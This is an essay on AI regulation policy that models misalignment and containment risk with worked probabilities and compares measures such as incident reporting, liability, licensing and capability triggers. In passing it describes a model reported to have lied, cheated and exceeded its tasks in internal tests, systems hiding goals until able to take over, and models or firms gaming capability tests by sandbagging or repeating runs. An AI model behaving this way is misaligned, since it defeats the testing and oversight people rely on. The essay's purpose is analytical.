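Suppose safety rules cut *q*, the chance that society fails to contain a misaligned system, from 50% to 5%. Customers, security staff and developers would still contain half of all misaligned systems without the rules, but the rules would raise that share to 19 out of 20.

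A technical-ease optimist puts *p*, the chance that standard methods leave a dangerous system misaligned, at 2%. The risk without rules is then 2% × 50%, or 1%. Rules would cut it by 0.9 percentage points, to 0.1%.

An institutional optimist puts *p* at 20%, so the risk with rules is 20% × 5%, which is also 1%. Repealing the rules would raise it by 9 percentage points, to 10%.

Both report a 1% risk under the policy they favour. Under the policy they don't favour, one expects a risk of 0.1% and the other expects 10%. A survey that asks for the chance of catastrophe without specifying which laws will be in force can't distinguish between them.

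Even optimists who think alignment is easy would want these rules if the rules had no downsides, because a 0.1% risk is better than a 1% risk. To oppose the rules on safety grounds, they have to believe that the rules are dangerous too.

### Counting the harm that rules could do

Suppose the rules themselves add a 2-point risk of catastrophe, mainly because a small group might use its authority over AI to take lasting control. Assume this risk is the same whether or not the rules contain misaligned systems. The total risk is as follows.

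| | If *p* is 2% | If *p* is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 1% | 10% |
| Rules that work | 2.1% | 3% |
| Rules that fail | 3% | 12% |

Having no rules is safest if *p* is 2%, but rules that work are much safer if *p* is 20%. Rules that fail are the worst outcome in both cases, because they add 2 percentage points of risk without any benefit.

Between 2% and 20% there is a value of *p* at which the rules do exactly as much good as harm:

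**break-even p = the rules' own risk ÷ (reduction in q × chance that the rules work)**

The break-even value of *p* is 0.02 ÷ 0.45, or about 4.4%, if the rules are sure to work, and 0.02 ÷ 0.225, or about 8.9%, if they have an even chance of working. Someone who is certain that *p* is 20% should want the rules even if their chance of working is as low as about 22%.

Few people can be certain of *p*, so their confidence in their estimate also matters. Someone who sees an 80% chance that *p* is 2% and a 20% chance that it is 20% has an average *p* of 5.6%. That is high enough to justify rules that are sure to work, but not rules that fail half the time. To reject even the reliable rules, a technical-ease optimist has to be at least 86% sure that *p* is 2%.

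The two mistakes also differ in size. If *p* is 20% and the rules would have worked, going without them makes the risk 10% instead of 3%, an increase of 7 points. If *p* is 2%, adopting rules raises the risk by 1.1 points if they work and 2 if they fail. But this difference comes from the assumption that the rules' own risk is small. If it were 5 points, either mistake would add about 4 points. If it were more than 9 points, having no rules would be better in every case in the table, because the rules could remove at most 9 points.

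Opponents of regulation can therefore be consistent even if alignment is hard, but only if they think the rules are very dangerous. Belrose's fear of permanent tyranny might justify a figure above 9 points for a decades-long worldwide ban, but hardly for a duty to report accidents. Each measure needs its own estimate, which most people arguing about "regulation" in general don't give.

The table also leaves out the non-catastrophic drawbacks of rules, such as compliance work and delays to useful medicines. These weaken the case for rules, most of all when *p* is small.

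### If alignment is hard and nobody built oversight

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra shows how this failure could begin. The company planned to launch the model in October 2026, and people expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive the company's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

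This is evidence for a sizeable *p*, since a leading developer used its standard methods and got a deceptive model. It is also evidence that one of the safeguards supposed to keep *q* small works, since the company caught the problem in its own tests. But OpenAI chose the tests and set the standard for passing them, and it could have set a lower standard.

Now suppose a company with weaker tests trains a similar model in a country whose lawmakers believed alignment was easy. The company releases the model, and thousands of businesses give it access to their email, accounts and software. The model occasionally lies about what it has done. Each business sees one or two incidents and takes them for ordinary faults. Nobody has to report these incidents, so no one connects them. By the time researchers find the pattern, many of the businesses can't easily work without the model.

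The government would then have to start without inspectors who knew the industry or a legal definition of a dangerous model. It could issue an emergency order, as American officials did in June 2026, but it would have to rely on the company to explain what had gone wrong. New York needed about 18 months to bring a fairly modest law into force, even when there was no crisis.

Stuart Russell gives a reason why the warning might come too late even if the government acted quickly. In an interview described in Gardels's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, he distinguishes the moment when people lose control of AI from an earlier moment that is much harder to notice, when the time left before losing control becomes shorter than the time needed to learn how to keep it. If researchers need five more years and AI will escape control in four, the world has already passed the earlier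 point and only a delay can help, even if nothing has visibly gone wrong.

Russell says most people he talks to think the world has already passed it. That is an impression from private conversations, and nobody can measure either length of time. But the distinction matters for anyone who plans to wait for evidence, because that evidence may come too late to act on.

The chief executive of one leading AI company told Russell that he expected no effective government intervention until there was a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. He considered this the best case, the alternative being that governments do nothing until a much larger catastrophe that may be irreversible. California and New York have since passed AI laws without a disaster, but those laws mostly require disclosure, and the executive meant intervention strong enough to stop a race between companies.

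### If alignment is easy and the rules entrench a few

The opposite failure would probably look like success for years. Suppose that after a frightening accident, a legislature requires a licence to train powerful models. Only three companies can meet the conditions, and their systems do exactly what the companies and the licensing officials want. There are no more serious accidents, and the officials take credit for this.

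Nobody could tell from this record that the licences were unnecessary. If *p* is 2%, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe from misalignment is 99.9% with working rules and 99% without them, so a period without one is almost no evidence of whether the rules were needed. The officials and the three companies would have every reason to presume that they were.

In the milder version of this failure, AI stays expensive, new companies can't enter the market and useful products arrive late. A later legislature could recover much of this loss by opening the market, as Congress did when it deregulated American airlines in 1978.

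The table's 2 points are for the severe version, in which a government or company uses obedient AI systems to escape control by anyone else. This would lack the warning signs people have learned to look for. Engineers recognise that something is wrong when a misaligned system lies or breaks into computers, but an obedient system that carries out an abusive order passes every alignment test. Incident reports and safety audits would reveal nothing unless they covered what the people in charge had asked the systems to do.

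### If the rules exist but don't work

The table assumes that failed rules leave *q* at 50%, but they can also raise it by giving customers false confidence. If *q* rose to 60% and *p* was 20%, the risk from misalignment would be 12%. The rules' own risk would bring the total to 14%, which is worse than any figure in the table.

Rules can stop working long after they are passed. Nuclear power has some of the oldest and strictest safety regulation of any industry, but in May 2025 the White House ordered a reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors. Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argue that governments are using a supposed AI arms race to justify making nuclear regulators less independent. They predict that political pressure will skew regulators' cost-benefit analysis, leading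 them to accept a greater risk of exposing people to radiation.

This is a forecast, and supporters of the reforms would say that the old rules were too strict. But if Guerra and Khlaaf are right, a new AI regulator would face greater risks, because it would lack decades of practice, have fewer trained inspectors, and oversee companies that were directly under pressure to win the race.

Slow rules could fail in a way that is harder to notice. Suppose a law requires tests before release, and officials take two years to agree on the tests. By then, developers do much of their riskiest work with models they never release, like those behind the Hugging Face hack. The regulator publishes a quarterly list of approved products, but the most dangerous systems aren't on it because the law doesn't require them to be tested.

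A regulator that never refuses anything might be overseeing a safe industry, or it might not be checking carefully enough. Someone who trusts institutions needs a way to tell which is true, since the whole case for a small *q* depends on it.

### If both premises fail

If standard methods often fail and governments can't write rules that work, the risk in the example is 10% without rules and 12% with them. Neither camp's favourite policy helps much. The remaining options are to find better methods, which lowers *p*, or to improve the institutions so that the rules work.

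Some people who think the problem is hard are more hopeful than this suggests, because they expect effort to reduce the risk. Greenblatt has written that the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% if there were the political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety work. According to Transformer, he considers the risk "very elastic to how much people try". His 7% is still seven times the figure either optimist started with, and it assumes a level of cooperation that governments haven't yet shown.

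People who think catastrophe is nearly certain may be tempted to try drastic measures with terrible side effects. In the discussion of Tabarrok's essay, Richard Ngo objected to this reasoning by quoting Scott Garrabrant, another AI safety researcher, who advises people who think everything is doomed to try not to make a mess. If they are right, humanity probably loses whatever they do. The best hope is that they are wrong, and in that case it would be bad if they had taken large risks on their own because of a mistaken belief.

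Ngo thought that the regulation wanted by people who put the risk above 80% might itself cause a catastrophe, for example through totalitarian government. Someone who puts the risk at 10% would then have good reason to fear their proposals.

Whether the advice is sound depends on how much the drastic measure would achieve. Suppose a pessimist is 90% sure that the situation is lost. If it isn't lost, the measure would add 10 percentage points of risk, so its expected harm is 10% of 10 points, or 1 point. If the measure would do nothing in the lost cases, Garrabrant is plainly right. But if it would prevent catastrophe in more than about 1.1% of them, it would reduce the overall risk.

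A pessimist might well believe that a pause has a better chance than that. Kokotajlo makes the same point with his comparison to surgery on a dying patient. The advice is a stronger argument against secret or unilateral action, which other people have no chance to correct, than against proposing a law. A pessimist who asks a legislature to act has to persuade people who estimate the risk differently, and they can refuse.

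### Why the premises can fail together

In the table, *p* and the success of the rules vary independently. In practice, a single fact about AI systems or political event can change both.

Deception is the clearest example. A system that hides its goals during training is harder to align, which raises *p*. It is also harder for testers, auditors and customers to catch, which raises *q*.

OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra, which GPT-6.1 Astra was meant to improve on, show how difficult this can be to judge. In one test, OpenAI tempted the model to cheat on hard problems under conditions much like those that had led to the Hugging Face incident, and the model cheated 0.0% of the time. But Greenblatt, who had helped investigate that incident, wrote that he was not encouraged to see several specific kinds of misbehaviour fall from a high rate in GPT-5.6 to about zero, as Transformer reported when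 the model launched. Such a drop could mean that the developer had fixed the underlying cause, or that training had removed only the behaviour that people were testing for.

OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra much less likely than its predecessor to take harmful actions in realistic browsing and office work. But the same safety overview described a trend that raised questions about how well people could monitor the model through its written reasoning, one of the main ways of checking its behaviour, and said OpenAI needed auditing methods that didn't depend on that reasoning. Within a month, the planned successor had failed OpenAI's safety tests, so a near-perfect score for one model didn't predict how the next would do.

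The effect on the earlier figures is large. Suppose one misaligned system in four is good at deception, and the rules catch only half of those while still catching 95% of the others. Then *q* with rules is:

**(¾ × 5%) + (¼ × 50%) = 16.25%**

If *p* is 20%, the risk from misalignment under the rules is 3.25%, more than three times the 1% that the institutional optimist reported. The rules are still worth having in this example, because they remove 6.75 points of risk and add 2. But the optimist estimated how well institutions handle ordinary failures, whereas *q* is about failures that got past the developer.

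#### Methods that nobody applies

Even the technical optimists' 1% risk is far too high by Russell's standard. In December 2025 he said that safe AI was possible, but that companies would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors or asteroids, and that they wouldn't do so without regulation. Making AI a million times safer would reduce a 10% risk to one in 10 million, which is 100,000 times lower than the optimists' 1%.

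His explanation is competition. Fortune (2026) reported in February that he believes the heads of the main AI companies all want to "disarm" but can't do it alone, because rivals would overtake them and investors would remove them. According to Gardels, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, have both said they would stop if everyone else did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by continuing, whatever the others do, though all would prefer that everyone stopped.

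A technical-ease optimist can therefore be right about the methods but wrong about *p*. Suppose the methods leave 2% of dangerous systems misaligned when a developer applies them carefully, and 20% when it rushes. If developers that rush build more than about one in seven dangerous systems, the average *p* is above 4.4%, and rules that work are worth their risks. The main purpose of those rules would be to make companies use methods that already exist.

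OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a counterexample of sorts, because the company gave up a major release while competing with rivals. Russell responded that it was about time, according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. But we can't infer from one decision what the company would do if a rival released a similar model the following week.

In October 2026 Russell said that a machine that knew exactly what people wanted and was perfectly aligned with them was an unattainable goal, and that he regretted having introduced the term "value alignment" in 2014 (InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026)). He objects to the usual way of building AI, in which people specify a goal and the system pursues it. That method works for a laboratory robot that can only drive to the lift and greet visitors, because its makers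 can foresee nearly everything it might do. But a powerful system in the outside world can satisfy the stated goal in ways that nobody foresaw. Russell compares this to King Midas, who was granted his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold.

This doesn't contradict his earlier statement, because a system can be safe without knowing exactly what people want, provided they can still correct it. But it is a problem for anyone who estimates *p* from how well models follow instructions, because a system can do exactly what someone asks and still produce a result they don't want, as happened with Midas's wish.

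#### Rules that have nothing to require

Institutional optimists depend on technical progress too. A law requiring companies to test for deception is of little use if no test can detect it. Gardels quotes Russell as saying that people inside the companies admit they don't know how to solve the control problem and aren't really working on it. The second claim is too sweeping, since all the leading companies employ alignment researchers, but a regulator still can't demand a solution that none of them has.

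When no adequate method exists, officials can either accept the best available test and risk giving false assurance, or refuse permission until someone invents a better one, which amounts to a pause. The harder alignment is, the closer any effective regulation comes to the extraordinary measures that Narayanan and Kapoor want to avoid. An institutional optimist who also expects light regulation to be enough is assuming that *p* isn't very high.

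*p* and *q* can also fall together. Better lie detectors and better ways of reading a model's internal activity would help developers correct a system, which lowers *p*, and would give auditors something reliable to check, which lowers *q*. Technical optimists have often argued that such tools are within reach, and if they are right, regulation is also more likely to work.

#### Confidence that undermines itself

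Forecasts that governments will respond well to AI risk can weaken their response. Governments act partly because campaigners, employees and worried voters press them to, and some of those people may stop if they hear that governments will act anyway.

Suppose *p* is 20%, and active campaigning gives a 75% chance of getting rules that work. By the figures in the table, the overall risk is then 4.75%. If a forecaster's reassurance leads people to relax and the chance falls to 40%, the risk rises to 7.2%. The forecast would have been right only if people had stayed alarmed.

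Barnett's 2023 forecast was open to this problem because he argued that the response would come without much prompting. The effect on voters is probably small, since few of them read forecasts of AI policy and accidents alarm people regardless. Funders and campaigners are more likely to be affected, because they do read these forecasts and can move their money and time elsewhere.

Technical optimism can undermine itself in a similar way. If officials and executives hear that alignment is nearly solved, they may cut funding for the work that was solving it. Jan Leike, whose team has reported much of the good news, told Transformer that the problem is solvable but hasn't been solved yet, and that researchers have to keep working on it.

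### Mistakes that can't be undone

A legislature can repeal a bad law and a company can withdraw a faulty product, so many mistakes are not final. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) derives how fast a society should adopt a promising technology when some of the harm might be permanent.

In the model, each sector of the economy can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at the start whether the new technology will turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster comes, the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become, and some of the sectors using it can't switch back. The paper's example is secondary schools, which might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it became clear that students were learning less.

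In simplified form, a sector should adopt the new technology when:

**gain from using it now > chance of a disaster now × chance of being unable to switch back × lasting loss**

Waiting helps here because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is disastrous. Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance that it is, and that the disaster would then take 20 years on average to occur. By Bayes' rule, the chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40.

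They also assume that half of the sectors using the technology couldn't switch back and that the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, society should take about 40 years to adopt the technology everywhere if it raises economic growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

Surprisingly, a faster-growing technology should spread more slowly in its most dangerous uses. It can do more damage when the disaster comes, and if future gains are very large, a short delay loses little of them, while a permanent disaster would lose most. The least harmful sectors should adopt it sooner, after about 9 years by the paper's formula, compared with about 18 for a slower-growing technology. Part of that initial wait comes from assuming that the new technology starts out no better than the old one.

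Without regulation, companies would adopt the technology too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a tax on each sector, equal to the expected harm that its companies ignore, would correct this. If governments can't set a different tax for each sector, they can keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

The timetable depends heavily on the initial estimate of risk. If the chance that the technology is disastrous were 2% instead of 20%, all else equal, the slower-growing technology could reach every sector in about 14 years instead of about 40. A technical optimist can therefore accept the whole model and still want much faster adoption than an institutional optimist does.

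Acemoglu and Lensman advise caution about their results because the numbers are so uncertain. One of their assumptions matters especially here: that society learns about the danger at the same rate however widely it uses the technology. Belrose would disagree, because she thinks people learn to make AI safe by working with it. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use might teach people how to avoid harm, which would be a reason to experiment in a few sectors first.

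They also assume that a year without incidents is evidence that AI is safe. It wouldn't be if a dangerous AI system would behave well until it was strong enough to take over, because the years before then would pass without incidents whether or not the system was dangerous. The chance of disaster would stay near 20% however long society waited, and waiting would help only if researchers used the time to find better ways of detecting deception.

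The old technology in the model is safe, and a sector that has waited can adopt the new one later. Some AI rules can be reversed in the same way. If a two-year delay in letting AI run power stations turned out to be unnecessary, the country would have lost two years of benefits but could start the next day. But if a small group had used a licensing law to gain lasting control, no legislature would be left to repeal it. The argument from irreversible harm therefore favours restrictions that a society can undo and counts against those that could take away that power.

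## Which rules survive a mistake by either side

Legislators have to choose rules before anyone knows which kind of optimist is mistaken. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest preferring policies that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them are wrong. They doubt that a compromise between rival camps would work. For example, limiting powerful AI to a few organizations might help to contain a superintelligent system, but it would also concentrate the market and make ordinary dangers worse.

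The table applies their test to ten measures. It assumes competent drafting, without which any of them could do worse.

| Measure | Benefit if alignment is hard | Cost if alignment is easy | Exposure to capture | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Outsiders learn of small failures, if anyone notices them | Some paperwork | Moderate: companies lobby over which incidents count | Yes |
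| Published safety frameworks | Outsiders can compare promises with conduct | Very little | Moderate: companies write their own promises | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Staff can reveal dangers that managers hide | Very little | Low | Yes |
| Legal protection for outside researchers | More people look for faults | Some people abuse the protection | Low, unless companies choose who qualifies | Yes |
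| Independent audits | Someone checks the company's claims | Fees and some delay | High if companies choose and pay their auditors | Yes |
| Liability | Prevention becomes cheaper than paying damages | Low, because safe systems harm few people | Low in court, higher if companies lobby for a cap | Yes |
| Licensing | Officials can stop a dangerous model | Delay, fewer competitors and more power for officials | High | Only against the wishes of those it favours |
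| Limits on open weights | Developers can still withdraw a model | Less outside research | High: sellers of closed models gain | Yes, but publishing a model can't be |
| Pause | Researchers and governments gain time | Lost benefits, and perhaps a jump afterwards | Moderate: companies seek exemptions | A short one can, but a worldwide one may need lasting powers |
| Public spending on resilience | Failures do less damage | Tax money, much of it useful anyway | Moderate: contractors steer the spending | Yes |

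### Rules that produce information

Most of the measures with few drawbacks give outsiders new information, which is valuable to anyone unsure about *p*, the chance that standard methods leave a dangerous system misaligned.

Suppose legislators see an 80% chance that alignment is easy and a 20% chance that it is hard. Strict rules would leave a total risk of 2.1% in the easy case and 3% in the hard one, while having no strict rules would leave 1% and 10%. If legislators must decide without knowing more, strict rules are better, with an average risk of about 2.3% rather than 2.8%. If they could first learn which case was true, they would adopt strict rules only in the hard case, and the average would fall to 1.4%. They will never get that certainty from incident reports and audits, but even partial evidence helps if they have it before they decide.

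In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) therefore want the first rules to produce evidence. They think postponing transparency rules until there is more evidence of harm is self-defeating, because companies hold much of that evidence. For example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users in February 2023. The company fixed the problem but never published a report on the decisions that had caused it, so other developers couldn't learn from them.

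Kapoor and Narayanan support several such rules, as do people who consider AI far more dangerous. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the agreement. Their co-authors, who include Kokotajlo, had written AI 2027, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. Some of the group had spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and found none.

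They agreed that developers should have to disclose their safety measures, and that independent auditors should examine systems during training as well as at the end. They also wanted stronger whistleblower protection and "safe harbors", which would protect outside researchers from legal action for testing a company's models. They all thought rapid progress in secret would be dangerous.

This was an agreement between institutional optimists and pessimists, and it included the view that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. Someone who thinks alignment is easy might reject that view, but technical-ease optimists have their own reasons to support disclosure. Pope wants to prevent lasting gaps between the AI available to the public and the AI available to elites, and nobody can spot such a gap if companies keep their best models secret.

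Audits are more open to abuse than the other measures in this group. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) favours audits and incident reporting because they let a government check companies' claims without drastically expanding its own capacity. But an auditor that depends on a company for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many securities with top ratings later failed. A regulator could instead assign the auditors and pay them from a levy on the whole industry.

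Resilience passes the test too, since a hospital with better software is safer even if no AI system ever attacks it. Its weakness is political. In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) draw on the argument that its benefits are spread so widely that each organisation invests too little. They add that technology companies have used the word "resilience" in campaigns against regulation, which can shift responsibility onto the people who have to adapt. They think companies that deploy AI agents should contribute to resilience as well, for example by giving customers monitoring tools that reveal failures early.

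### Whether weak rules lead to strong ones

Some people who fear extinction worry that light rules will achieve too little. Michael Dickens (2026), in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, would like an international agreement to ban superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe. He doubts that weak rules can do much about misalignment directly, but he describes several ways they could help later:

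- Officials would learn who is able to build advanced AI, which they would need to know to enforce a ban.
- Published tests and protected whistleblowers would make frightening behaviour more visible, and that might prompt a government to act.
- Politicians who had passed one AI law might find it easier to pass a stronger one.

Weak rules could also raise the risk. A legislature that has passed a modest law may feel it has dealt with the problem, and campaigners may spend time on that law that they could have spent on a stronger one. Dickens also considers whether regulation might keep companies from adopting better safety measures on their own, but he finds this hard to believe, given their records.

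Psychologists have studied whether people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a large one. Dickens cites a 1983 review of these experiments that found mixed results, with people sometimes becoming less likely to agree. California is a more hopeful example, because its officials recommended much stronger rules less than a year after SB 53 took effect. But the incidents of summer 2026 prompted those recommendations, and officials might have made them without the earlier law.

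Dickens thinks whistleblower protection has no downside but only a small effect. He expects less from incident reporting than from tests for dangerous capabilities, because reporting helps only if an incident happens and someone detects it before it is too late. Many incidents did happen in the months after he wrote this in June 2026, but Australia did not hear about the breach of its Medicare portal for three months, which supports his worry about timing.

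He concludes that weak rules are good and strong rules are much better. An optimist who expects alignment to be easy but fears licensing could accept his analysis and still oppose a disclosure law, because it makes licensing more likely. Agreement on disclosure may therefore be less secure than it looks.

### Liability without agreement about the risk

Before officials can license a model, they have to decide how much risk is acceptable. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, argues that liability avoids this problem because what a company pays depends on the harm its systems actually do. A careful developer will pay little if alignment is easy and more if it is hard, whether or not legislators foresaw the harm.

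Weil prefers strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable business, and the agent secretly steals people's identities. The user couldn't have known, and the victims may not be able to name a precaution the developer should have taken. Under a Rhode Island bill Weil helped design, the developer would pay if nobody else was at fault.

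Catastrophes are a harder case, because no company could pay for one and the courts might not survive it. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, would make companies pay for near misses instead:

**extra damages = chance that the system would cause a catastrophe × harm from the catastrophe**

In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. Ordinary damages are $10 million. But the court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, so it adds $2 billion, or $20 million per victim.

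The original disagreement also affects that 0.2% estimate. A witness who thought alignment was easy might put the chance a thousand times lower, which would reduce the extra damages to only $2 million. Weil accepts that the chance is hard to estimate, but says that every policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate, and that a jury would at least know how the system had failed. Legislators might also have to change the law, since American courts usually award such damages only for malice or recklessness.

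Some developers might underestimate the danger and deploy a risky system despite the threat of lawsuits. Weil therefore suggests making companies insure their most capable systems before deployment, because an insurer would be more cautious. A company that had neither an affordable policy nor enough capital of its own would have to wait, so insurers would in effect issue licences.

Neither measure works well if near misses are unlikely. Developers and insurers who expect either no accident or a catastrophe have little to fear from the courts, so they may accept too much risk. Weil acknowledges this limit, though he sees no strong reason to think near misses will be rare.

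### Permission and limits on release

People disagree more deeply about requiring advance permission for models and limiting their publication. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), Kapoor and Narayanan argued against both, saying they benefit only established companies. Some supporters of oversight also consider licensing premature. According to *AI Model Registries* (2024), licensing works in mature industries, where people understand the risks and know how to reduce them, but methods for evaluating the safety of AI are still immature. A registry, in which developers record basic facts about their models, would need fewer resources and could inform a licensing scheme later.

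In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as licensing that depends at least partly on experiments with the product, as it does for medicines. They think a simple version would work poorly for the most advanced AI models, for several reasons. One is that a drug company can usually test a medicine on the disease it is meant to treat, but a general-purpose model has no such fixed use.

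The best argument for licensing is that the milder measures mostly work after something has gone wrong. If a system behaves well until it can do unrecoverable damage, there may be no earlier incident to report, and suing afterwards may be impossible. Only a rule that can stop the model beforehand would help, provided that officials can recognise the danger. But if alignment is easy, the same rule gives a few officials and companies power over an important technology for no benefit. Better drafting can reduce this tradeoff but not remove it.

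Limits on open weights involve a similar choice. A government can lift a limit later, but nobody can recall a published model, so there is reason for caution about the most dangerous models. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that limits also carry risks. If only a few companies can build the best models, only their researchers have the deep access that safety work needs. And if thousands of products rely on one model, a single flaw affects all of them, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

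A fixed delay before publishing a model would do less harm than a ban if either side were wrong. The developer could first give outside researchers and the operators of hospitals and power grids access to the model for several months. They would have time to test it and prepare defenses, and the model would still become public unless the tests found something serious.

### If alignment is easy, is proof cheap?

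In other high-risk industries, the manufacturer has to show that its product is acceptably safe. *Affirmative safety* (2024) applies this principle to AI. In *Reframing the burden of proof*, Akash (2023) objects to assuming that a model is safe whenever evaluators fail to find a danger, and wants developers to provide evidence of safety instead.

This suggests that optimists who think alignment is easy should object least to mandatory testing. If they are right, a developer's models should nearly always pass a fair test, and the test should cost little compared with training.

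The reply is that showing a system to be safe can cost much more than making it safe. Even in the simplest case, rare failures take many trials to rule out:

**highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of trials without a failure**

If the trials are independent, a tester who sees no failures in 3,000 of them can rule out a failure rate above one in a thousand with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in a million with the same confidence takes 3 million such trials. Pope would point out that developers can run millions of trials, so the number alone isn't a serious obstacle. But the trials also have to resemble real use, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

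Commenters on *Reframing the burden of proof* raised both difficulties. One quoted the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who thinks that checking a model for deception could be harder than preventing it, because the checker faces a capable model that is already trying to escape detection. Hubinger also fears that once officials treat a particular test as proof of safety, companies will stop working on deception that the test can't find.

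Another commenter said a duty to prove safety beyond reasonable doubt amounted to a ban, because nobody knew what such a proof would look like. Akash replied that regulators could accept several kinds of evidence, including evidence about how the developer trained the model. But one standard he suggested was a nearly complete understanding of how the model makes decisions. Byrnes thinks explaining even a one-word answer might take decades, so this standard would stop development for a long time.

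Experience with safety cases supports the reply. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting (*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026)). *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a trial in which a customer, RobotCorp, tried to build on a safety case from Google DeepMind. DeepMind had argued that scheming by its model couldn't cause severe harm inside Google. That argument relied partly on Google's oversight, which a customer doesn't get with the model, so RobotCorp had to design its own controls and found it hard to prove them safe.

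A safety case arguing that the model was harmless anywhere because it was aligned would have solved RobotCorp's problem, but the people who ran the trial knew of no such case for any model. Belrose's white-box argument would lead us to expect this, since gradient descent can improve a model that nobody understands. The lack of such a case isn't evidence that models are misaligned, because alignment could be easy to achieve but hard to prove.

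The argument from cheap proof therefore works for a duty to run specified tests and publish the results, but not for a duty to prove that a model is safe. Optimists who make this reply must also explain why they are so confident themselves if no auditor could confirm at reasonable cost that a model is safe. They can fairly answer that general evidence about training supports a low estimate of *p* across many models, while a licence requires proof about one. But this evidence can't identify which models are exceptions.

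### Expiry dates and capability triggers

Legislators can limit the damage from an unnecessary rule by having it expire after a few years unless the legislature renews it. Without an expiry date, opponents of a needless licensing law have to win a vote to repeal it over the opposition of the companies and officials who benefit from it.

A useful rule with an expiry date can lapse while it is still needed. A 2015 American law protected companies from lawsuits for sharing information about cyberattacks. It expired after ten years, at the end of September 2025, as the federal government was shutting down, and Congress took about six weeks to restore it. If a rule needs renewal every three years and each renewal has an 80% chance of passing, the rule has about a 51% chance of surviving three votes. Renewal would be less likely after quiet years, even if the danger remained.

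Rules can also outlast their expiry dates. The Patriot Act, which widened the American government's surveillance powers after the attacks of September 2001, set 16 of its provisions to expire, but Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. An expiry date also doesn't protect against a group that has already gained enough control to ignore it.

A capability trigger delays a rule until it is needed. For example, developers might have to undergo audits only once a model could break into a well-defended network without human help. People who expect slow progress can accept such a rule because it would impose no burden for years, and people who expect fast progress can accept it because it would apply as soon as the danger appeared. A technical-ease optimist may still object that the rule would apply to a powerful model even if the model were perfectly obedient.

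A trigger is only as reliable as the tests that determine whether it has been met. *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world* predicts that companies will present new and more dangerous models as small improvements on old ones to avoid recertifying them. It compares this to the Boeing 737 MAX, which Boeing presented as an update of an earlier aircraft. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

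A company could also cheat by repeating a test. Suppose a model has the dangerous capability, but one test run in five misses it. If the company runs the test ten times, it has an 89% chance of getting at least one result that keeps the model below the trigger, and it can report only that one. The company could also train the model to do badly on that test, or the model might do badly on purpose. Tests also go out of date, as the official standards do in one of the stories in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*.

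Outside testers can prevent some of this if they choose the tests, update them often and judge a model by its best performance, not its average. They also need access to models that companies use only internally. A licensing rule could combine the two devices, starting when these testers find a dangerous capability and ending after three years unless the legislature renews it. Incident reporting shouldn't expire, because it costs little and legislators would need the reports to decide whether to renew the licensing rule.
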